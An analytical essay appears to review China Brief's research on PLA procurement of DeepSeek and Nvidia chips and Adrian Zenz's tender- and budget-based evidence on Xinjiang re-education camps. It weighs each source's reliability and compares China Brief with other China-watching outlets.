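The argument about suppliers is weaker still. Cheung and Lau write that private firms won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, and their main example is Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, which builds its computers around Huawei's processors. They say its defence contracts were worth tens of millions of renminbi, all for AI hardware. The contracts are decent evidence that the PLA buys Chinese-made AI computers, but those computers could run DeepSeek's models or someone else's.

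The article concludes from these contracts that the PLA's traditional suppliers can't meet its needs, but a lower price would explain them equally well. 100 Trust may also have won contracts by falsifying its bids. In February 2026, the PLA banned the company from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article in The Diplomat.

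A much larger study also gives reason to doubt that the old suppliers were failing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 notices of AI contracts the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the fifteen organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned companies or defence research institutes. CSET's data cover every kind of AI and end before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, so private firms could still have won most of the DeepSeek contracts.

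The evidence in the section on policing is similarly mixed. Chinese police researchers write about using DeepSeek to search surveillance video, combine case files and draft incident reports. Cheung and Lau sensibly add that most of this is still at the pilot stage, and that police mainly use DeepSeek for paperwork and other basic tasks. But their source for the last point is Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State*, which came out in 2024, before the DeepSeek models that the police articles discuss. It can support their remark that Chinese policing needs a lot of manpower, but not a claim about how police use DeepSeek.

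### What other researchers found

Jamestown gave Reuters an early copy of the article, and Reuters published its own investigation on the same day. Its reporters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. They saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba. They couldn't verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. Reuters also says Jamestown found that DeepSeek notices became more frequent during 2025, but Jamestown's published article gives no figures for this trend.

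Reuters found one product closer to battlefield use than anything in the China Brief article. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. The unveiling doesn't mean that the PLA has bought the vehicle.

In another of the article's examples, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds for each scenario, which is hardly realistic. Reuters couldn't verify the claim.

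The patents complicate Cheung and Lau's account of Chinese self-reliance. Over two years, academics at NUDT and seven other universities with defence ties filed 35 patent applications that mentioned A100 chips from the American company Nvidia, and only 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Some of the Nvidia chips may have reached China before the United States banned their export in 2022, but military researchers evidently hadn't given up American hardware.

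CSET's work is a more independent check than the Reuters investigation because it began with its own collection of documents. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that its analysts had read PLA requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. This confirms Cheung and Lau's main finding but suggests that DeepSeek is one of several suppliers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines what the PLA wants AI to do, which Cheung and Lau mostly leave out in discussing the notices. The PLA's interests include systems that process large amounts of public information to inform strategic decisions.

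*Artificial Eyes*, a report by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, concludes that the PLA "very likely" uses DeepSeek among other models in its intelligence work. *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), from FDD, a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Beijing, describes a *South China Morning Post* story from March 2025, seven months before Cheung and Lau's article. According to that story, the PLA had begun to use DeepSeek in several non-combat roles and was exploring its value in combat. Together, these reports make some use by the PLA likely, though its use in combat units remains unproven.

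DeepSeek, Norinco and China's defence ministry didn't answer Reuters' questions, and Huawei declined to comment. The State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. That claim goes well beyond Cheung and Lau's evidence, because a unit that buys a server to run a freely available model may never deal with DeepSeek. The State Department may have had other evidence, but Reuters quotes none.

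Newspapers later used the research more carefully. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* cites Jamestown only for one of the better-supported claims, that the PLA has awarded contracts to companies that rely on Huawei's chips.

### Llama before DeepSeek, and Nvidia's chips after it

A year earlier, Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, had used Chinese research papers to show that military researchers were building on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. Researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences had turned a version with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions and open-source intelligence, work similar to China Brief's own. In the researchers' tests, ChatBIT beat Vicuna, another model based on Llama, on BLEU and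 ROUGE scores. These measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer, so a high score doesn't prove that an answer is correct. In another paper, engineers at a state-owned aircraft company used Llama 2 to choose jamming tactics and improved the results of a simulation by about 25 to 31 percent. These are all tests, so they don't support Cheung's description of Llama-based models as "Deployed" in one heading, or his conclusion that they "are improving the country's national defense capabilities".

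Cheung was more careful when he spoke to reporters. Daily Maverick (2024) quotes him as saying that PLA experts had been "trying to leverage" such models. Meta didn't dispute the research. One of its policy directors, Molly Montgomery, replied, "Any use of our models by the People's Liberation Army is unauthorized", as BTW Media reported. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Cheung rightly pointed out that the company had no practical way to enforce the ban. A few days later Meta announced that it was working with partners such as Lockheed Martin to bring Llama to the US government, including the military, according to Fortune (2024).

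In April 2026 Cheung and Lau returned to procurement records with *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*. Its summary begins with the finding that US export controls on the most advanced AI chips "imposed meaningful constraints until January 2026", when Washington began to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200. Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200*, an unsigned account of the research, describes tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions in late 2025. Some specified "domestic chips" with 141 gigabytes of memory, which matched the H200 and no Chinese chip then in production. Others specified the "H20", a weaker Nvidia chip, but required performance that the H20 can't deliver. This is a clever use of tenders, because a buyer can disguise a chip's name but still has to tell suppliers what the chip must do. The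 tenders are good evidence of what the institutions wanted, but they can't show how many institutions got the chips.

A Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, which NDTV carried in December 2025, found that Chinese buyers were getting the H200 chip on the grey market. One professor in Beijing advertised that his laboratory owned eight. This is better evidence of possession than a tender, which shows only an intention to buy. When Bloomberg reported that universities with military ties were seeking the H200, the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that it opposed the "politicisation" of technological and economic issues, but did not address the documents.

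The largest of these studies is Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), written for the data company WireScreen. Costello analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. PLA units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, as The Wire China reported. Readers can judge from these counts how common such requests were, which they can't do from "dozens".

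Even an award notice that names the winner and the price can be incomplete. In November 2026, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* that a university with close ties to the PLA had bought H200s the month before. The university had named a supplier for two cards at a total price of 874,700 yuan. But EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200 Cards* (2026) points out that the award notice doesn't confirm that the cards arrived or where they came from. "Bought" is therefore a safer word for this deal than "received".

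## The Xinjiang research and China Brief's place among Western outlets

Seven years before Cheung and Lau searched the PLA's tenders for DeepSeek, Adrian Zenz wrote in China Brief about political re-education camps in Xinjiang, using tenders as evidence. Xinjiang, in northwestern China, is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. From 2017 the authorities there held very large numbers of Uyghurs in the camps. Zenz worked at the European School of Culture and Theology in Korntal, Germany, and did this research from government websites.

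### From police jobs to camps

Zenz began with job adverts. Xinjiang had advertised its public jobs online since 2006, as a step towards openness. For *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* (2017), Zenz and James Leibold, who teaches at La Trobe University in Melbourne, collected the adverts for security jobs from hundreds of local websites. They counted 31,687 jobs in 2016, more than three times as many as the year before. In their second article, which the Jamestown Foundation published in September 2017, they reported 90,866 for the twelve months to July 2017.

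Not all advertised jobs are filled, and the two authors accounted for this by estimating that local governments fill 80 to 90 percent of such posts. Most of the 2016 jobs were at "convenience police stations", which provided umbrellas and phone chargers and carried out round-the-clock surveillance.

By early 2018, eyewitnesses had told Western reporters about a network of camps. A Chinese consul general in Kazakhstan replied that "we do not have such an idea in China". In *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang*, Zenz (2018) tried to refute this denial with the government's own documents. He found 73 tenders for building or upgrading re-education facilities, worth 682 million yuan, or about $108 million. Nearly all dated from or after March 2017, when the region issued rules calling for "transformation through education". Officials asked for perimeter walls,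 barbed wire, watchtowers and guard rooms, and in one case a camera system with "no dead angles".

The job notices are consistent with the tenders. Qitai County wanted 200 assistant police for its "training center", and other counties did not require teachers to have a degree but preferred those with army or police experience. Akto County reported that in 2017 it had spent 383.4 million yuan, almost a tenth of its budget, on security projects that included "transformation through education centers".

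This is strong evidence that officials were setting up guarded re-education centres, which is all Zenz had to show. A county has little reason to ask builders for watchtowers around an ordinary school, and Akto's report records money already spent, so it goes beyond a plan. The tenders are much weaker evidence of the camps' scale because, as Zenz acknowledged, they cover only a fraction of the building work.

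By the autumn Beijing had changed its account, and officials now said the centres taught job skills to people guilty of minor offences. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Re-Education and Securitization Campaign*, Zenz responded by examining the region's spending. If Xinjiang had been opening trade schools, its spending on vocational education should have risen in 2017, but it fell. Spending under the budget headings that cover nearly all security construction rose by almost 20 billion yuan, or 213 percent. Nine counties with detailed accounts spent 106.8 million yuan on vocational education, of which only 4.7 million went on construction.

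This is the best of Zenz's China Brief articles because he tested the government's explanation against figures the government had compiled for other reasons. He also kept a copy of Ruoqiang County's re-education figures, which the county later removed from its website. The removal is a good reason for the rule on saving pages that Jamestown has since adopted.

The budgets can also be misleading. The 20 billion yuan can't all have gone on camps, since Xinjiang was also building police stations at the time. The 73 tenders add up to about 3 percent of that sum. Zenz also took flat spending on courts and prosecutors as a sign that few camp detainees had been tried. He may well have been right about the camps, but the budgets didn't reflect the rise in prosecutions across the region. Brophy, in *Dismissing China's repression in Xinjiang*, notes that these went from 41,305 in 2016 to 215,823 in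 2017.

### Where the million came from

In the May 2018 article, Zenz estimated that the camps held, or had held, between several hundred thousand and just over one million people. He called such estimates "speculative". Most readers of China Brief saw the number without the calculation, which was in a longer paper that he corrected that September.

Jessica Batke supplied it eight months later in the online magazine ChinaFile. According to Batke, in *Where did the one million figure for detentions in Xinjiang's camps come from?*, Zenz started from a list of about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties. Someone in the Chinese security services had apparently leaked it to Istiqlal, a Uyghur exile broadcaster in Turkey, and it later appeared in *Newsweek Japan*. The list left out several large cities, so Zenz had to estimate the rest:

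1. He took 27 counties where nearly everyone belonged to a Muslim minority and worked out what share of adults the list showed in detention.
2. He rounded that share down to 10 percent and applied it to all areas where minorities were the majority.
3. He halved it to 5 percent for areas where most people were Han, China's main ethnic group, because reports suggested that detention was less common there.

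Batke gives the share in the first step as 12.3 percent, but the numbers printed beside it (693,273 detainees among 4.45 million adults) work out to 15.6 percent. One of the three figures must be wrong. The error doesn't change the result, since Zenz rounded down to 10 percent.

The rounding makes the estimate cautious only if the list is genuine, in which case a million is probably too low. If Istiqlal or its source invented the list, the upper figure loses its basis, though the tenders and budgets remain as evidence.

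A second estimate came from Chinese Human Rights Defenders (CHRD), a nonprofit in Washington. CHRD interviewed eight Uyghurs from eight villages, whose guesses at the local detention rate ranged from 8 to 20 percent and averaged 12.8 percent. CHRD also rounded down to 10 percent and estimated 1.1 million detainees for the whole region. The two estimates used different data, but they agree closely partly because both parties rounded to the same number. Batke judged the figure of one million credible but imprecise, which seems right.

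Later evidence has mostly supported it. Agence France-Presse reviewed more than 1,500 public documents and found that one county's education bureau had ordered 194,000 Chinese-language practice books and 11,310 pairs of shoes in a single month. In 2019 Zenz raised his range to between 900,000 and 1.8 million. In May 2022 ChinaFile published his analysis of files that an anonymous hacker had obtained from police computers in two counties. Spreadsheets covering more than 280,000 residents of Konasheher County show over 12 percent of adults in camps or prisons in 2018. That figure is a direct count rather than an extrapolation, but it covers one county in the heavily Uyghur south and includes ordinary prisoners.

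### From China Brief to the United Nations

The May 2018 article spread quickly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Jamestown Analyst Adrian Zenz Interviewed, Cited in Numerous Outlets* lists *The Economist*, the Associated Press, *Le Monde* and *El País*, which put the story on its front page. Five days after publication, the *Washington Post* based its main editorial on the research, and an American ambassador, Kelley Currie, cited the editorial in a speech at the UN. CNN (2018) reported on the budget article that November. The *New York Review of Books* credited Zenz with finding 78 bids, five more than the China Brief article lists, perhaps because the *Review*'s writer used the longer paper.

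In August 2018 a UN committee spoke of "many credible reports" that China was holding a million Uyghurs. It named no sources, so nobody can tell how much it relied on Zenz.

Zenz (2018) gave written testimony to a House subcommittee that September, using excerpts from an academic paper he wrote with Leibold rather than his China Brief articles. His institution had asked him not to name it publicly in connection with this research, but China Brief printed its name both before and after the hearing. Zenz (2023) testified again, to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The UN refugee agency keeps a copy of the 2017 article by Zenz and Leibold in its database, with a note that the agency doesn't necessarily endorse the contents.

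### What the critics objected to

Beijing's main claim is that the figure of one million was made up. Xinhua's *Beijing hits back at Pompeo's slanders against China* (2020) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, Zhao Lijian, who said that an American-funded group had invented it after eight interviews. That describes CHRD's estimate, not Zenz's. Xinhua's *Full Text* (2021), a long rebuttal of Zenz, repeats the point and adds that CHRD reached the figure by taking 10 percent of Xinjiang's 20 million people, though that would be two million.

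The same rebuttal mocks Zenz for relying on witnesses who claimed to know what lay behind a wall too high to see over. Its passage on the camps doesn't mention that, for the May 2018 article, he got his information about the walls, wire and watchtowers from government tenders.

The Grayzone, an American website, made the better objection that Zenz's figure rests on a single report from Istiqlal, a channel with a separatist agenda. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN repeated this in *Ajit Singh on Xinjiang misinformation* (2020). The objection is largely true of Zenz's upper estimate, but not of his lower one, which he based on informants, press reports and official documents. Nor does it apply to his evidence that the camps existed. China Law & Policy's *When Journalism Is not Journalism* (2020) complained that the Grayzone article was mostly about the characters of Zenz and CHRD.

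The fullest recent attack comes from the left. Prashad and Chak (2026), in *The Idea of the 'Uyghur Genocide' and the Realities of Xinjiang*, present the 2017 China Brief articles as the start of a campaign against China. They write that the articles drew little interest at first, but *The Economist* cited the March 2017 article within two months, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Jamestown Analysts Cited by The Economist* (2017). They also write that Zenz came from the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist body in Washington. He works there now, but the note under the March 2017 article gives his affiliation as the German school.

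Prashad and Chak also warn that satellite images can't show how people live, that leaked documents can be forgeries, and that exiles have reasons to exaggerate. Each warning is fair on its own, but none applies to the tenders and budgets from Chinese government websites that China Brief had mostly published. They concede that official Chinese sources are "self-justifying", but rely heavily on them for their own account of Xinjiang's development.

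David Brophy, a historian of the Uyghurs at the University of Sydney, discovered that several sources cited in their article didn't exist, including an essay it attributed to the Chinese scholar Wang Hui. Prashad apologised and, according to Brophy, denied using AI. Hioe (2026) points out that critics who concentrate on Zenz pass over many other researchers and the Xinjiang Victims Database, which draws mainly on open Chinese-language material.

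Brophy is a useful witness because he shares some of the critics' politics. He distrusts governments that have exploited the issue, and he doubts that "genocide" is the best word for what happened. Zenz had moved towards that word in a June 2020 Jamestown report on birth control in Xinjiang, writing that the findings met one of the criteria in the UN Genocide Convention. The US government adopted the term in January 2021. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) uses a different legal category, crimes against humanity. The tenders and budgets of 2018 can't settle whether "genocide" is the right term, because genocide depends on intent.

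### Other outlets on China

China Brief publishes too quickly for the checks that academic journals apply, though both Beijing's critics and its defenders treat it as a research journal. The Xinjiang research shows the difference because it appeared in several kinds of publication. China Brief published the evidence from the tenders in May 2018, while the camps were still filling up. Zenz's article on the same campaign appeared in a 2019 issue of *Central Asian Survey*, an academic journal. ChinaFile, rather than China Brief, explained to ordinary readers how he had reached his estimate of a million detainees.

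China Brief's closest ancestor is *China News Analysis*, which the Hungarian Jesuit László Ladány founded in Hong Kong in 1953. Foreigners could hardly travel in China then, so Ladány worked from Chinese newspapers and radio broadcasts. The newsletter lasted until 1998, three years before China Brief began. *The China Quarterly*, which dates from 1960, is the leading academic journal on modern China and is peer-reviewed.

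China Leadership Monitor is closer to China Brief in subject and readership, but it gives authors space for longer articles. Grose's *The Patient Labor of Assimilation* takes 26 minutes to read by the site's estimate, about three times as long as a typical China Brief article. It uses government reports, county blogs and the diaries of party officials to argue that long prison sentences have replaced the camps. The American Foreign Policy Council's *China Policy Monitor* instead publishes short summaries of recent news. ChinaFile describes itself in *Adrian Zenz* (2018) as a mixture of "original and selectively syndicated reporting and commentary", and it has carried work from China Brief.

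| Outlet | Main sources | Pace | Who checks | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Brief | Chinese-language documents and media | about every two weeks | editors | officials, analysts, journalists |
| *China News Analysis* | Chinese press and radio | weekly at first | editor | scholars, diplomats, journalists |
| *The China Quarterly* | fieldwork, archives, surveys, texts | quarterly, after months of review | outside scholars | academics |
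| China Leadership Monitor | party texts, officials' careers | quarterly | editors | analysts, officials, academics |
| *China Policy Monitor* | news reports | frequent short bulletins | editors | policymakers |
| ChinaFile | reporting, essays, some documents | as pieces are ready | editors | general readers |

China Brief is most useful when a document is new and an official needs to know about it soon. Outside review is worth the wait for a number that governments will repeat for years. Zenz seems to have taken the same view with the police files, since he published his full case for their authenticity in a peer-reviewed journal and a shorter account in ChinaFile.

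### How much a party text can tell

All these outlets except *China Policy Monitor* rely to some degree on an idea that Ladány's readers would have recognised, that a dictatorship has to tell its own officials what to do and outsiders can read those instructions. The essayist Simon Leys, who admired Ladány, compared this reading to swallowing sawdust by the bucketful, but he thought it worth doing because even dishonest propaganda has to start from some facts.

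In ChinaFile's *Return of the Pekingologist* (2026), Zenz defends a modern version of Pekingology, the Cold War practice of studying Beijing from its newspapers. He argues that data security laws now treat ordinary research inside China as possible espionage, so scholars must go back to working from a distance. He links to a *China Quarterly* survey in which Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex found that about a quarter of scholars working in Chinese archives had been refused material. His argument is a good case for using documents, but it doesn't show that any particular reading of them is correct.

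Zenz's handling of the police files shows the risk. The files include a June 2018 speech in which Zhao Kezhi, the minister of public security, said that separatist and related ideas had influenced two million people in Xinjiang, and that religious extremism had influenced more than two million in the south. Zenz treats this as further evidence that China interned between one and two million people. But he admits that Zhao never said the state had detained or would detain either group, so the speech is weak evidence of how many people were interned. The minister's complaints about overcrowded prisons, and the Konasheher spreadsheets, are much better evidence.

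Andrew Chubb raised a related objection in China Brief itself in 2013. His two articles argued that the belligerent officers who often appeared in the Chinese media were doing propaganda work, and that foreigners were wrong to treat their threats as the policy of a hawkish faction. An editor in Washington looking for news will tend to notice the general who threatens war before the one who discusses logistics. The remedy is to ask who wrote a text and for whom. By that test, an instruction to police or a request to builders deserves more trust than a television interview, because its author needs the reader to act on it.

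Alice Miller, who edited China Leadership Monitor until 2018, was sceptical of another habit, explaining leadership politics as contests between factions. She had analysed Chinese media for the US government, and preferred to compare official texts over time for changes in wording and rank. Her objection applies to much of China Brief, from Willy Lam's unnamed insiders in 2001 to the factional account of the 2025 purge. The usual reply is that the party hides its quarrels, so analysts who wait for official confirmation will learn of them only after someone has fallen from power. That's true, but it doesn't help readers judge which rumours are reliable.

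Close reading of Chinese sources can also lead to less alarming conclusions. China has more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2019. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese sources to argue that this continues a practice dating from the 1960s, with China's leaders sizing the force according to whom they consider the main adversary. Many people in Washington see a race for parity with the United States. A government that accepts Zhang's argument would expect the buildup to depend on what the United States does.

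Officials most want answers to that kind of question. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, recalls a conference on the PLA at which people kept asking how China would react to various American military moves. Miller and Paul Godwin had tried to answer that question from official texts in a 2013 study for the US National Defense University. They found that before China fought India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, Beijing issued a series of public warnings, which grew sharper and came from more authoritative sources as war approached. An analyst who knows this sequence can tell a routine protest from a serious threat. But the cases are few and old, and a leader who has read the same study could skip the warnings.
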